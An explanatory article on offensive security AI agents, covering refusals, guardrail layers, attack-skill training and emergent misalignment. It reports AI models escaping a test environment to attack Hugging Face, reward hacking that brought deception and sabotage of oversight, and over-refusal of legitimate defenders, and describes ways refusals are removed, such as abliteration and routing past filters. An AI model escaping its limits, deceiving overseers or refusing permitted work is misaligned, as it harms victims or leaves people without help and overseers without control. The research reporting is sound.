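# Offensive security agents built without harmlessness training

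## Penetration testing, refusals and why some agents are built to comply

Offensive security agents are AI systems that attack computer systems on command so that the owners can find and fix weaknesses before an intruder exploits them. Human specialists have long done this work, which is called penetration testing. General AI assistants may refuse to do it because their developers train them to decline many requests that look like hacking. In response, security firms sell testing agents, large AI laboratories offer less restricted versions of their models to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, and other groups publish models that anyone can download and that seldom refuse requests.

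A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* collects several official definitions, one of which describes "real attacks on real systems and data" using the tools that actual attackers use. Testers mostly look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would. IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* gives the usual order of work. Testers first obtain authorization and gather information about the target, then scan it for openings, then try to break in. Once inside, they document what an attacker could do from there, such as copying data out or moving to neighbouring systems. They finish with a written report of findings, evidence and recommended repairs.

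The scope of a penetration test is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorized. Testers and owners agree on it in the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before the test begins. From then on, a tester does almost everything a criminal would do, and a reader could not tell them apart from the log of commands alone. Without the owner's permission, the same commands are unauthorized access, which is a crime in most countries. A tester who attacks a machine that the owner did not list has taken an out-of-scope action, even if the rest of the test was done properly. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for attack skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. OpenAI had asked for attacks on the test's own targets, but Hugging Face had not agreed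 to any attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is the program or sequence of steps that turns the flaw into unauthorized access or control. Developing an exploit for a known vulnerability can be difficult. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, his commentary on the July incident, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that a model that can act on vulnerabilities is far more dangerous than one that can only discover them. Security people practise exploiting vulnerabilities on capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the player proves success by recovering a hidden string. Researchers like the format for testing AI because a program can grade it by checking the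 string.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness lets the model act over many steps, so it can run a scan, read the result and choose the next command.

Developers of general assistants give their models harmlessness training, which makes a model refuse requests that the developer considers harmful. A model's refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that it refuses. Companies that run models on their own machines usually add system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors outside the model that block or flag requests and outputs.

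### The same request from an owner and an intruder

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, argues in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that one can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The suspect code may be unreachable in practice, depend on a rare configuration, or not allow what the developers fear. Testers therefore build a controlled attack, use the result to decide how urgent the repair is, and run the attack again afterwards to check that the repair blocks it.

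A penetration tester and an intruder would ask a model for the same attack in the same words. The tester has permission, but the contract that grants it is outside the conversation, and an intruder can easily claim to have permission too. A model that only receives text therefore has little basis for telling them apart.

Kindo, a company that sells software for coordinating AI systems, is the main sponsor of WhiteRabbitNeo, an open-weight security model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). In SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo's vice president of product, Andy Manoske, argues that security teams need to write exploits to find out which flaws in their own infrastructure an attacker could use, and that the major models will not write them. A model for this purpose, he says, "must be uncensored". He grants that adversaries can use it equally well, but compares it to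 Metasploit, an open-source exploit toolkit that met similar hostility when it appeared. According to SecurityWeek, criminals turned out to produce their own exploits at least as fast as Metasploit did, and penetration testers gained the most from the toolkit.

The major models' refusals do not show that penetration testers need an uncensored model, because a provider that checks who its users are could relax its restrictions for some of them and keep them for everybody else. The laboratories now run such programmes. The comparison with Metasploit is also inexact, since a toolkit ships a collection of exploits that defenders can study one by one, whereas a model writes code for whatever flaw the user brings. Manoske's partial answer is that WhiteRabbitNeo tries to write exploit code that security products recognize easily, since honest testers have no need to disguise theirs. But anyone who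 has the parameters can retrain the model to remove this behaviour.

Ordinary models refused 12.2% of defenders' requests in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), though all the requests were legitimate. The paper examined 2,390 single-turn conversations from a United States college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Counting deflections and answers too vague to act on, the refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. Across the three models, it reached 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak settings) and 34.3% for malware analysis, while no requests for log analysis were refused.

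Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for instance by stating that the student was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues reworded such requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. They guess that an explicit justification may mark a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false credentials people use to talk a model out of its restrictions. They also tried to predict refusals from the requests alone. Security keywords and claims of permission did little better than chance (0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning reached 0.827. The models appear to have reacted to a request's general closeness to harmful material rather than to a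 list of forbidden words.

These were 2024 models, and another experiment suggests the opposite. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four general models attacked a deliberately weak system in what was presented as authorized penetration testing. If a model refused in the first steps, the harness restated the authorization once, and no refusal persisted after that. The paper withdraws an earlier draft's 42% refusal rate for Claude because it had counted the provider's capacity failures as refusals.

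The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because the students got one answer to each request, while the attacking agents had a professional brief and a harness that prompted them twice. Together, the results make general models' refusals look erratic, since they stopped a student from securing a server but did not stop an agent from attacking one.

By 2026 the complaints had shifted towards the filters that providers run around their models. Hugging Face's case is the best documented. After the July intrusion, its security team wanted AI agents to read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests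 because, as Hugging Face puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face did not name the models, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the switch to GLM-5.2 attracted more attention than the attack.

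After the July incident, Hugging Face recommends only having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group, goes much further and argues that the organization using a model should control its safeguards. One of its proposals is a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the request to a smaller, unrestricted model. Cisco Talos also asserts that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face's account does not support this. A more serious problem is that the organization using the model could be a criminal group as well as a hospital. The proposal makes sense only if attackers already have what they need, which Cisco Talos assumes. The July incident is good evidence that filters can lock out defenders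 when they need a model most. It does little to support Cisco Talos' assumption, because the attacker turned out to be a laboratory's own models and no criminal had chosen an unrestricted tool.

In another case, in October 2026, intruders stole customers' access keys from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The South Korean broadcaster SBS relays co-creator Dax Raad's account in *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*. He described models that helped with the investigation at first but stopped once it reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode then obtained a less restricted model through an OpenAI programme for verified defenders. Smaller teams may find that route harder. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found one that could be fixed with a single line, and the safeguards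 then stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several working days, provide an identity document and give up special terms on data retention. This is a single angry anecdote, but the obstacles it lists are real for a small company.

Some firms would want local models even if hosted ones refused nothing, because they need to keep their work confidential. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit company Crowdfense, told reporters that his team finds flaws and builds exploits on local systems to keep the material in house. An unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to InternetUA.

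### Where a restraint can sit

"Guardrails" are several separate measures, and a developer can remove some and keep others, though much of this dispute treats them as one thing. According to the statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI gave its models "reduced cyber refusals" for the July test and switched off the filters it runs for the public, but kept a network restriction.

Harmlessness training builds restraints into a model's weights. Every copy of the model includes them, but anyone who has a copy can remove them with further training.

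System-level safeguards run on the provider's machines, so a person who downloads a model does not get them. To a user, a block by these safeguards can look the same as a refusal by the model itself, but the two leave different traces. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts both as refusals. It records one when a model writes an apology or a policy phrase and uses no tool, or when the provider returns a signal that its content filter has acted. The first refusal to reach the harness ends the attempt, which on attack tasks then normally counts as a failure. A low score can therefore reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

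The harness can restrict which addresses an agent may reach and which tools it may run, and it can require a person to approve a step. The scope of a test also belongs in the harness, because harmlessness training can teach a model that breaking into computers is bad, but not which machines one customer authorized on one day. A limit in the harness can still fail if the software enforcing it has flaws, and OpenAI's models got past theirs by finding such flaws.

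Access rules govern who may use a model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are forms of vetted access. Users who prove their identity get fewer automatic refusals, but plainly harmful actions are still banned.

The law can punish people and companies for intrusion whatever their software permits, and it can also restrict the supply of that software. In June 2026 the United States imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Begeek's French report *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* says that the government later lifted them in part, returning Fable 5 to general access on 1 July and reopening Mythos 5 only to approved American organizations.

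### Four kinds of system

The systems that people describe as having no harmlessness constraints lack different items from this list.

| Kind of system | Refusals in the weights | Provider's filters | Who sets the harness limits | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent around a general model | Usually intact, often ineffective | Usually active | The vendor, with the customer | The vendor's and the model provider's terms |
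| Laboratory's cyber version | Reduced | Relaxed, with some bans kept | Mostly the user | Vetting of users |
| Open-weight security model | Few or none by design | None when the user runs it | The user | Little beyond a licence |
| General open-weight model with refusals removed | Deliberately cancelled | None when the user runs it | The user | Little beyond a licence |

The commercial agent may contain a model with all its harmlessness training in place. It complies because of the professional brief in its harness, much like the setup in the 400-run experiment. The vendor still depends on the model's provider, whose next filter could stop the product from working.

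A laboratory's cyber version of its model refuses fewer requests because the laboratory verifies who is using it. But verified users complain in InternetUA that the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third.

The two open-weight kinds lack nearly the same restraints but differ in skill. Developers trained security models such as WhiteRabbitNeo to find flaws and write exploits. Like the first two kinds, these are purpose-built offensive agents, which developers design or train to carry out attacks when an authorized user asks. A general model with its refusals removed has only the attack skill it had before. The usual method, "abliteration", finds the patterns by which a model identifies harmful requests and cancels them in the weights. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that after abliteration,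 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 on a safety benchmark from the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism. The benchmark concerns terrorism and measures only whether a model provides what the user asks for, so it doesn't measure how well the altered model would attack a network. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

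Having open weights does not alone put a model in either of the last two rows. On the same benchmark, unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. GLM-5.2 belongs somewhere in between. Hugging Face mentions no change to its weights, yet the model worked through thousands of attack commands that hosted models had rejected. No provider's filter screened its requests, and whatever harmlessness training it had did not prevent it from doing that job. Hugging Face had no reason to test whether it would have refused to write the attack.

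## How training supplies attack skill and reduces refusals

Training an offensive agent can change both how well a language model attacks and how readily it attempts an attack. Either can change alone. Abliteration, for instance, removes refusals without adding attack skill. A developer can also teach a model to find and exploit software flaws, then train it to refuse most requests to do so.

Researchers who train attack models mostly report success rates before and after training, which do not separate gains in skill from reductions in refusals. The starting models can usually solve some of the tasks, so they were already attempting them, and most of the later improvement is probably due to skill.

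### Learning from write-ups

The most plentiful training material is write-ups, the step-by-step solutions people publish after breaking into a practice machine or finishing a contest task. Developers turn write-ups into questions with worked answers and fine-tune a model on them, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word of the answer. No commands run during this training, so it rewards text like the expert's whether or not the commands would work on a slightly different machine.

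In *xOffense*, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines, with machine-written reasoning added to the answers, and on instructions and responses from the WhiteRabbitNeo project. They then ran the tuned model in a harness that splits a penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, tracks dependencies between tasks, and replans when a task fails.

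The main test was AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. The tuned model completed 24 of them and the untuned one completed 10. On the 11 tasks that use real, published vulnerabilities, the tuned model completed six, up from three before tuning. It also completed three of the four cryptography tasks, which no other model in the comparison completed.

Much of the gain was in reliability, because the untuned model could already complete many of the smaller steps that make up AutoPenBench's tasks, but only occasionally. Each model had five tries. The untuned model completed 52% of the steps at least once but succeeded in only 23% of all its tries, compared with 79% and 61% for the tuned model.

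The comparison with larger models is weaker evidence. GPT-4o completed seven tasks and Llama 3.1 405B completed ten, but Llama ran in another team's harness, so the difference could come from the harness as well as the model. Phung and colleagues also acknowledge that their training material over-represents some classes of flaw, and that part of the improvement may reflect quirks of the data rather than better reasoning. Their practice targets had no active defences.

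### Learning from recorded runs

The record of an agent's run includes the failed attempts that write-ups tend to leave out, because it logs every command and the computer's output. Developers can have an existing model attempt many exercises, keep the runs that recovered the flag, and fine-tune another model to imitate them. The training works as it does with write-ups, except that a program has confirmed that each run succeeded.

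*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 658 working capture-the-flag tasks built from a public teaching archive. Preparing a task by hand can take an expert an hour, so the team had a language model write the set-up files. Two open-weight models solved 274 of the tasks. The team kept at most two runs per task, 486 in total, so that easy tasks would not dominate. Training on these runs raised Qwen3-32B's average on three sets of contest tasks from 22.0% to 31.9%.

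The results behind that average were very uneven. The tuned model solved 83.5% of the high-school tasks, 10.4% of the university tasks and 17.5% of the professional ones. Of the 658 training tasks, 228 concerned cryptography and only 21 concerned web applications, although websites are a common target of paid tests. The 384 tasks that neither teacher model solved contributed no examples, so this kind of training mostly passes on what another model could already do.

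Zhuo and colleagues gave the teacher models hints from contestants' write-ups to get more successful runs. They first removed the flags from the hints, because a model given the flag could submit it without solving the task, and afterwards deleted the hints from the records. They also varied details such as file paths between attempts to keep the models from relying on accidental features of one machine. Qwen3-Coder, one of the teachers, solved 211 tasks with these variations and 169 without, though some of the gain may have come from variations that happened to repair broken set-ups.

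Hints can also teach a student to guess, because a teacher that has seen the solution may take a step that nothing on the screen justifies. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) compared training on runs from a teacher that could see the solution with training on runs from one that could not. The teacher succeeded more often when it could see the solution, but the runs without it produced the more reliable student.

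Many contest machines become unavailable when the contest ends, so *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did without them. One language model played the contestant. Another played the computer's terminal and made up the output of each command, guided by a write-up and the flag. When the contestant got stuck, the second model could include a hint in the output.

The simulated terminal may invent output that no real computer would produce. The team kept only runs that ended with the correct flag, and had a model compare each run with the write-up. But the simulated terminal already held the flag, so recovering it does not prove that the commands would have worked on a real computer. Qwen3-32B evidently still learned something from these runs. Training on 9,464 of them brought it to 33.4% on the same three sets, slightly above the result from the 486 real runs, but with nearly twenty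 times as many examples.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Several of the recent systems use a method called group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a training signal:

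signal = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails equally, the training signal is zero and the model learns nothing, which is one reason developers often fine-tune on solved examples first.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and describes a shift in the field from imitating experts to learning from automatic rewards. According to the survey, learning from rewards lets an agent find undocumented attacks, which imitation does not allow.

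*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with rewards in two stages. The model first earned points for predicting the commands in more than 500 expert walkthroughs, with full credit for an exact match and partial credit for a similar command. It then attacked live contest tasks. Capturing the flag earned 1 point, each command that ran properly earned 0.1, and each failed command subtracted 0.1. The trained model completed 24.2% of AutoPenBench and 15.0% of Cybench, a set of professional contest tasks.

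The small rewards help because a beginner rarely captures a flag and would otherwise get no feedback. They also create a possible shortcut, since ten pointless commands that run without error bring as much reward as capturing the flag. Normann and colleagues avoided this by giving their speed bonus only when the attack succeeded. Their task was privilege escalation, which means starting from an ordinary user's account on a Linux computer and gaining full control. The agent proved it had succeeded by reading a secret that only the administrator can open.

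Within 20 rounds of interaction, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after imitating successful runs and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The test used programs and passwords that had not appeared in training, so the model had not simply memorized solutions. But all its remaining failures came from the one family of weaknesses deliberately left out of training.

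The quality of an automatic reward depends on the program that awards it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained a general model to trigger known bugs in real software. A crash alone was weak evidence that the model had triggered the intended bug, because complex programs can crash in dozens of ways. Language models used as judges gave different verdicts on the same attempt. Xiaomi therefore based the reward on whether the type of fault and the crash location in the code matched the original bug report.

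Planning is harder to score because a plan doesn't capture a flag, so Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in *Pen-Strategist*. They trained Qwen3-14B to read a summary of a tester's findings so far and propose the next move with a reason. GPT-4o rated how closely the proposal matched the one in an expert's write-up, comparing the logic, the evidence cited, the decision and the tools. The material covered 240 practice machines. People worked through 40 of them by hand, and the coding agent Claude Code converted existing write-ups for the other 200.

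The tuned model's rating on test machines rose from 0.39 to 0.73, above Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 0.65 and GPT-5 at 0.62. This rating overstates its skill because the test used the same criteria as the training reward. A sound plan would also lose points for differing from the expert's, whereas a model can capture a flag by any route that works.

A better test was to use the tuned model as the planner in three existing penetration-testing agents. On six machines that were not in the training data, the agents completed between 43% and 53% more sub-tasks than with GPT-5 as planner. The size of this gain is uncertain, because in a separate comparison on three of the machines, one of the same agents gained only about 22% from the new planner.

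### Why a captured flag says nothing about permission

A captured flag shows that the agent got in, but not whether anyone had allowed the route it took. In the reward that Kong and colleagues publish for their live contest tasks, every term depends on whether a command ran or whether the agent found the flag. Two runs that capture the same flag with the same number of commands therefore earn the same reward, even if one of them passes through a machine that the owner never listed.

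An ordinary contest exercise contains only things that the player is supposed to attack, so the model never encounters a useful target that it should leave alone. A developer could add a penalty for out-of-scope actions, but would then have to place forbidden machines in the exercises and make them useful to an attacker. Otherwise, the model would have no reason to touch them and would learn nothing from the penalty.

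In xOffense, the model receives the scope as text in its instructions at the start of a test. For real deployments, Phung and colleagues recommend limits on network access, logs of what the system does, and human approval of high-impact decisions. All of these are outside the model's weights. Whether the model stays within a written limit depends on how well it follows instructions, which the team's scores for completed tasks do not measure.

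### Tuned models against newer general ones

When tuned models outperformed general models, the general models were usually ones that are now old. xOffense was compared with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Pentest-R1 came second to Gemini 2.5 Flash on AutoPenBench. Even in 2025, CTF-Dojo's model scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 39.0% on the same contest tasks.

Newer rivals have narrowed or reversed the leads where researchers included them. In the privilege-escalation test by Normann and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run when agents had 20 rounds. The researchers' own model was ahead only when agents had five rounds, by 78.3% to 66.7%. In another comparison, twelve security professionals each ranked plans from Pen-Strategist, GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet for five scenarios. They ranked Pen-Strategist first 3.4 percentage points more often than Claude, a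 margin of about two rankings in 60.

In one contrary result, two of the three agents that used Pen-Strategist's planner completed more of the sub-tasks on the six practice machines than Claude Code, which completed 45.8% working alone. But those agents had a harness made for penetration testing, which Claude Code lacked.

The scores also don't show how much of a model's lead came from skill. Contests now supply both the training exercises and the tests, and He and colleagues argue that a success rate alone cannot distinguish real ability from a good fit to the benchmark. Meanwhile, developers of general models, including Xiaomi, have begun to include attack exercises in training, which leaves less for specialist training to add.

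The case for small tuned models is stronger on cost and privacy. Normann and colleagues estimate that their model costs about 83 times less per successful attack than Claude Opus 4.7. It also runs on a single consumer graphics card, which suits firms that keep such work in house.

### How refusals fall

The most direct way to lower a model's refusal rate is to fine-tune it on requests followed by full answers. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the examples contain, so if every attack request in them gets working help, the model becomes unlikely to refuse. Write-ups turned into questions and answers have this form. xOffense's training material may therefore have made the model more compliant as well as more skilled. Phung and colleagues report success rates but not refusal rates.

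A developer can also start from a model that nobody has trained to refuse. A language model first learns to predict text, and most of its refusals come from later training. A developer who takes the weights from before that later stage and adds only security training has little refusal behaviour to remove.

Training can also reduce refusals without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that refuses captures no flag, so it scores below the group's average whenever another attempt at the same task succeeds, and training then makes refusing less likely. Fine-tuning on unrelated material can also weaken refusals, because it changes the same weights that produce them. Attack training might similarly affect behaviour unrelated to security.

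Cosine sells a penetration-testing product, Argus Red, on the promise that its model will not refuse. According to *We post-trained a model that pen tests instead of refusing*, dk189's launch post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Cosine fine-tuned the open-weight general model Kimi K2.6 on write-ups from a decade of capture-the-flag contests, then used reinforcement learning to reward working exploits. The post argues that most AI security tools are wrappers around general models and inherit their refusals.

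These are the maker's claims, and the post offers little support for them. It gives no refusal rate for Kimi K2.6 before or after the training, and no score on a standard attack benchmark. Its only example is an arithmetic flaw that Argus Red's read-only code scanner found in a demonstration banking application, which Google publishes with some deliberate vulnerabilities. The claim about refusals concerns a different mode, which attacks running systems and was not open to the public.

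Replies to the post cast doubt on whether such training is needed to get compliance. One user reported running DeepSeek on old contest tasks for weeks without a refusal, after telling it little more than that it was playing a contest. Another said that Claude Opus and Sonnet attacked services belonging to the user's employer once the models had enough context about who owned them, while Fable refused in the same harness. These are anecdotes, but they fit the 400-run experiment in which a professional brief was enough to keep general models attacking.

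dk189 draws a wider conclusion, that refusals in open-weight models are only "a speed bump" if a team of five can train them away. That is plausible for willingness. It says less about skill, for which the post has no measurements.

The post's author also writes that Cosine trained the model to "just run the authorised stuff". A reward for working exploits could not have taught it what is authorized. In the launch post, the author asks readers how to restrict such a tool, since proving control of a web domain does not prove permission to attack it. An employee may be able to change a company's website without authority to order a penetration test, and the server behind the site may belong to somebody else.

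## Whether attack training changes a model's other behaviour

Training a model to break into computers may also change its other behaviour. The model might become more willing to help with harmful requests unrelated to security. It might also become deceptive or hostile towards its own user, which would be a serious fault in an agent that handles a customer's passwords. There is much stronger evidence that training on security material weakens a model's other refusals than that it makes the model hostile.

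### Insecure code and the legitimate-purpose control

The worry about hostility comes mainly from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

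The 20% figure overstates how common such answers were. It comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control set with the same insecure answers, but in which the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure coding. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The team hypothesises that providing insecure code on request makes sense without malicious intent, whereas hiding a flaw from a user does not.

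Most attack training is more like the control than the main experiment. The goal of a capture-the-flag task is to carry out an attack, and the write-up describes one, so nobody is deceived. But the control models only wrote short pieces of code, without attacking anything or using tools, and they learned from examples rather than rewards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that a stated purpose helps because, when the prompt already accounts for an answer, training can make that answer likely without changing the model much in general. Misalignment fell sharply when they added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples and removed it before testing. A prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not.

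Later work makes the control result less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the legitimate-purpose training with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o, trained the same way as GPT-4.1, reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

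That matters for offensive agents because a penetration-testing brief normally states that the work is authorized. If attack training leaves a similar hidden effect, the brief could trigger it on every job, and a developer who tests the model with ordinary chat questions would miss it. Mixing harmless data into the training might not prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

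### Which kinds of training produce the effect

Many kinds of bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that they produced it with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of 26.8% to 34.5% after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material.

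Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any bad-advice training, it scored 7% for misalignment because it failed in a few areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. This suggests that leaving out harmlessness training does not by itself make a model hostile.

Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Developers of offensive agents often combine weak refusals with reinforcement learning too, but they reward the model for exploits that complete the user's task rather than for answers that mislead the user.

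Cheating during training may be the more realistic danger. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, but they saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Security exercises can contain similar loopholes, such as rewards for commands that achieve nothing. An attack model that learned to exploit them might also learn to deceive the people who check its work, though nobody in these studies tested that.

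To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues looked for features, patterns of internal activity that match recognizable concepts. One feature, linked to toxic characters in text, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, training a model on answers that a villain might give strengthens the villain's whole character in the model. Neither team tested whether writing exploits for a consenting owner strengthens the same features. If it does, stating that the owner has given permission protects against misalignment less than the control suggests.

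Many models do not consistently show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment became measurable, so stopping training earlier avoided most of the harm.

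This is mildly good news for local security models, many of which are far smaller. But size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model will show the effect, because Betley and colleagues found it in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical and security fine-tuning had a stronger effect than insecure code.

### Lost refusals outside security

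In 2023, Qi and colleagues were among the first to report that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can make a model less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in agents. Training Llama 3.1 8B on harmless web-browsing tasks raised its success rate on such tasks from 2.4% to 22.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful web tasks the model completed from 23.8% to 61.9% and lowered its refusal rate on them from 31.7% to 7.9%.

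Greater skill explains part of the rise in harmful completions, since two other models completed far more harmful web tasks after training even though they refused slightly more often. But after training on coding tasks, all five models tested refused less often. Ordinary agent training can therefore reduce refusals even when the data contains no attacks.

The best-known study of fine-tuning on cybersecurity data is ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), *CyberLLMInstruct*. Its dataset has 54,928 instruction-response pairs, which mix teaching material with openly malicious content such as phishing and malware. The team fine-tuned seven open-weight models on it and scored their resistance to ten classes of security problem from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). An automated tool produced the test attacks, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Every model's score fell in every class. The table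 shows each model's accuracy on 10,000 cybersecurity questions and its score for prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model's input to change its behaviour.

| Model | Prompt-injection score, before → after | Cybersecurity accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 4.8% → 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 74.8% → 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 54.1% → 66.1% |
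| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 36.0% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 71.3% → 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 43.3% → 59.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 66.1% → 74.8% |

The losses are large, but their cause cannot be determined from this study. ElZemity and colleagues did not train comparison models on an equal amount of non-security material, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the malicious examples from that of the harmless ones. They also trained heavily, passing through the whole dataset ten times. The scores measure how easily an attacker can manipulate a model or make it leak information, so they don't show that a tuned model would act against its user unprompted.

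*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how reducing only a model's cybersecurity refusals affects its other refusals. In Mistral 7B, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity requests and from 94% to 64% on a separate set of general safety prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 93% to 10% and from 98% to 91%, respectively. Refusals of toxic requests hardly changed in either model. The paper calls this spillover "emergent misalignment", but it measured only refusals, so its results show that the models complied with more harmful requests, not that they became malicious unprompted.

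### Attempts to unlock security alone

The uneven spillover suggests that a developer might be able to remove refusals about security and keep the rest. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried this on 24 models for a security vendor. Some models lost refusals on every subject, others barely changed, and only a few lost mainly those about security.

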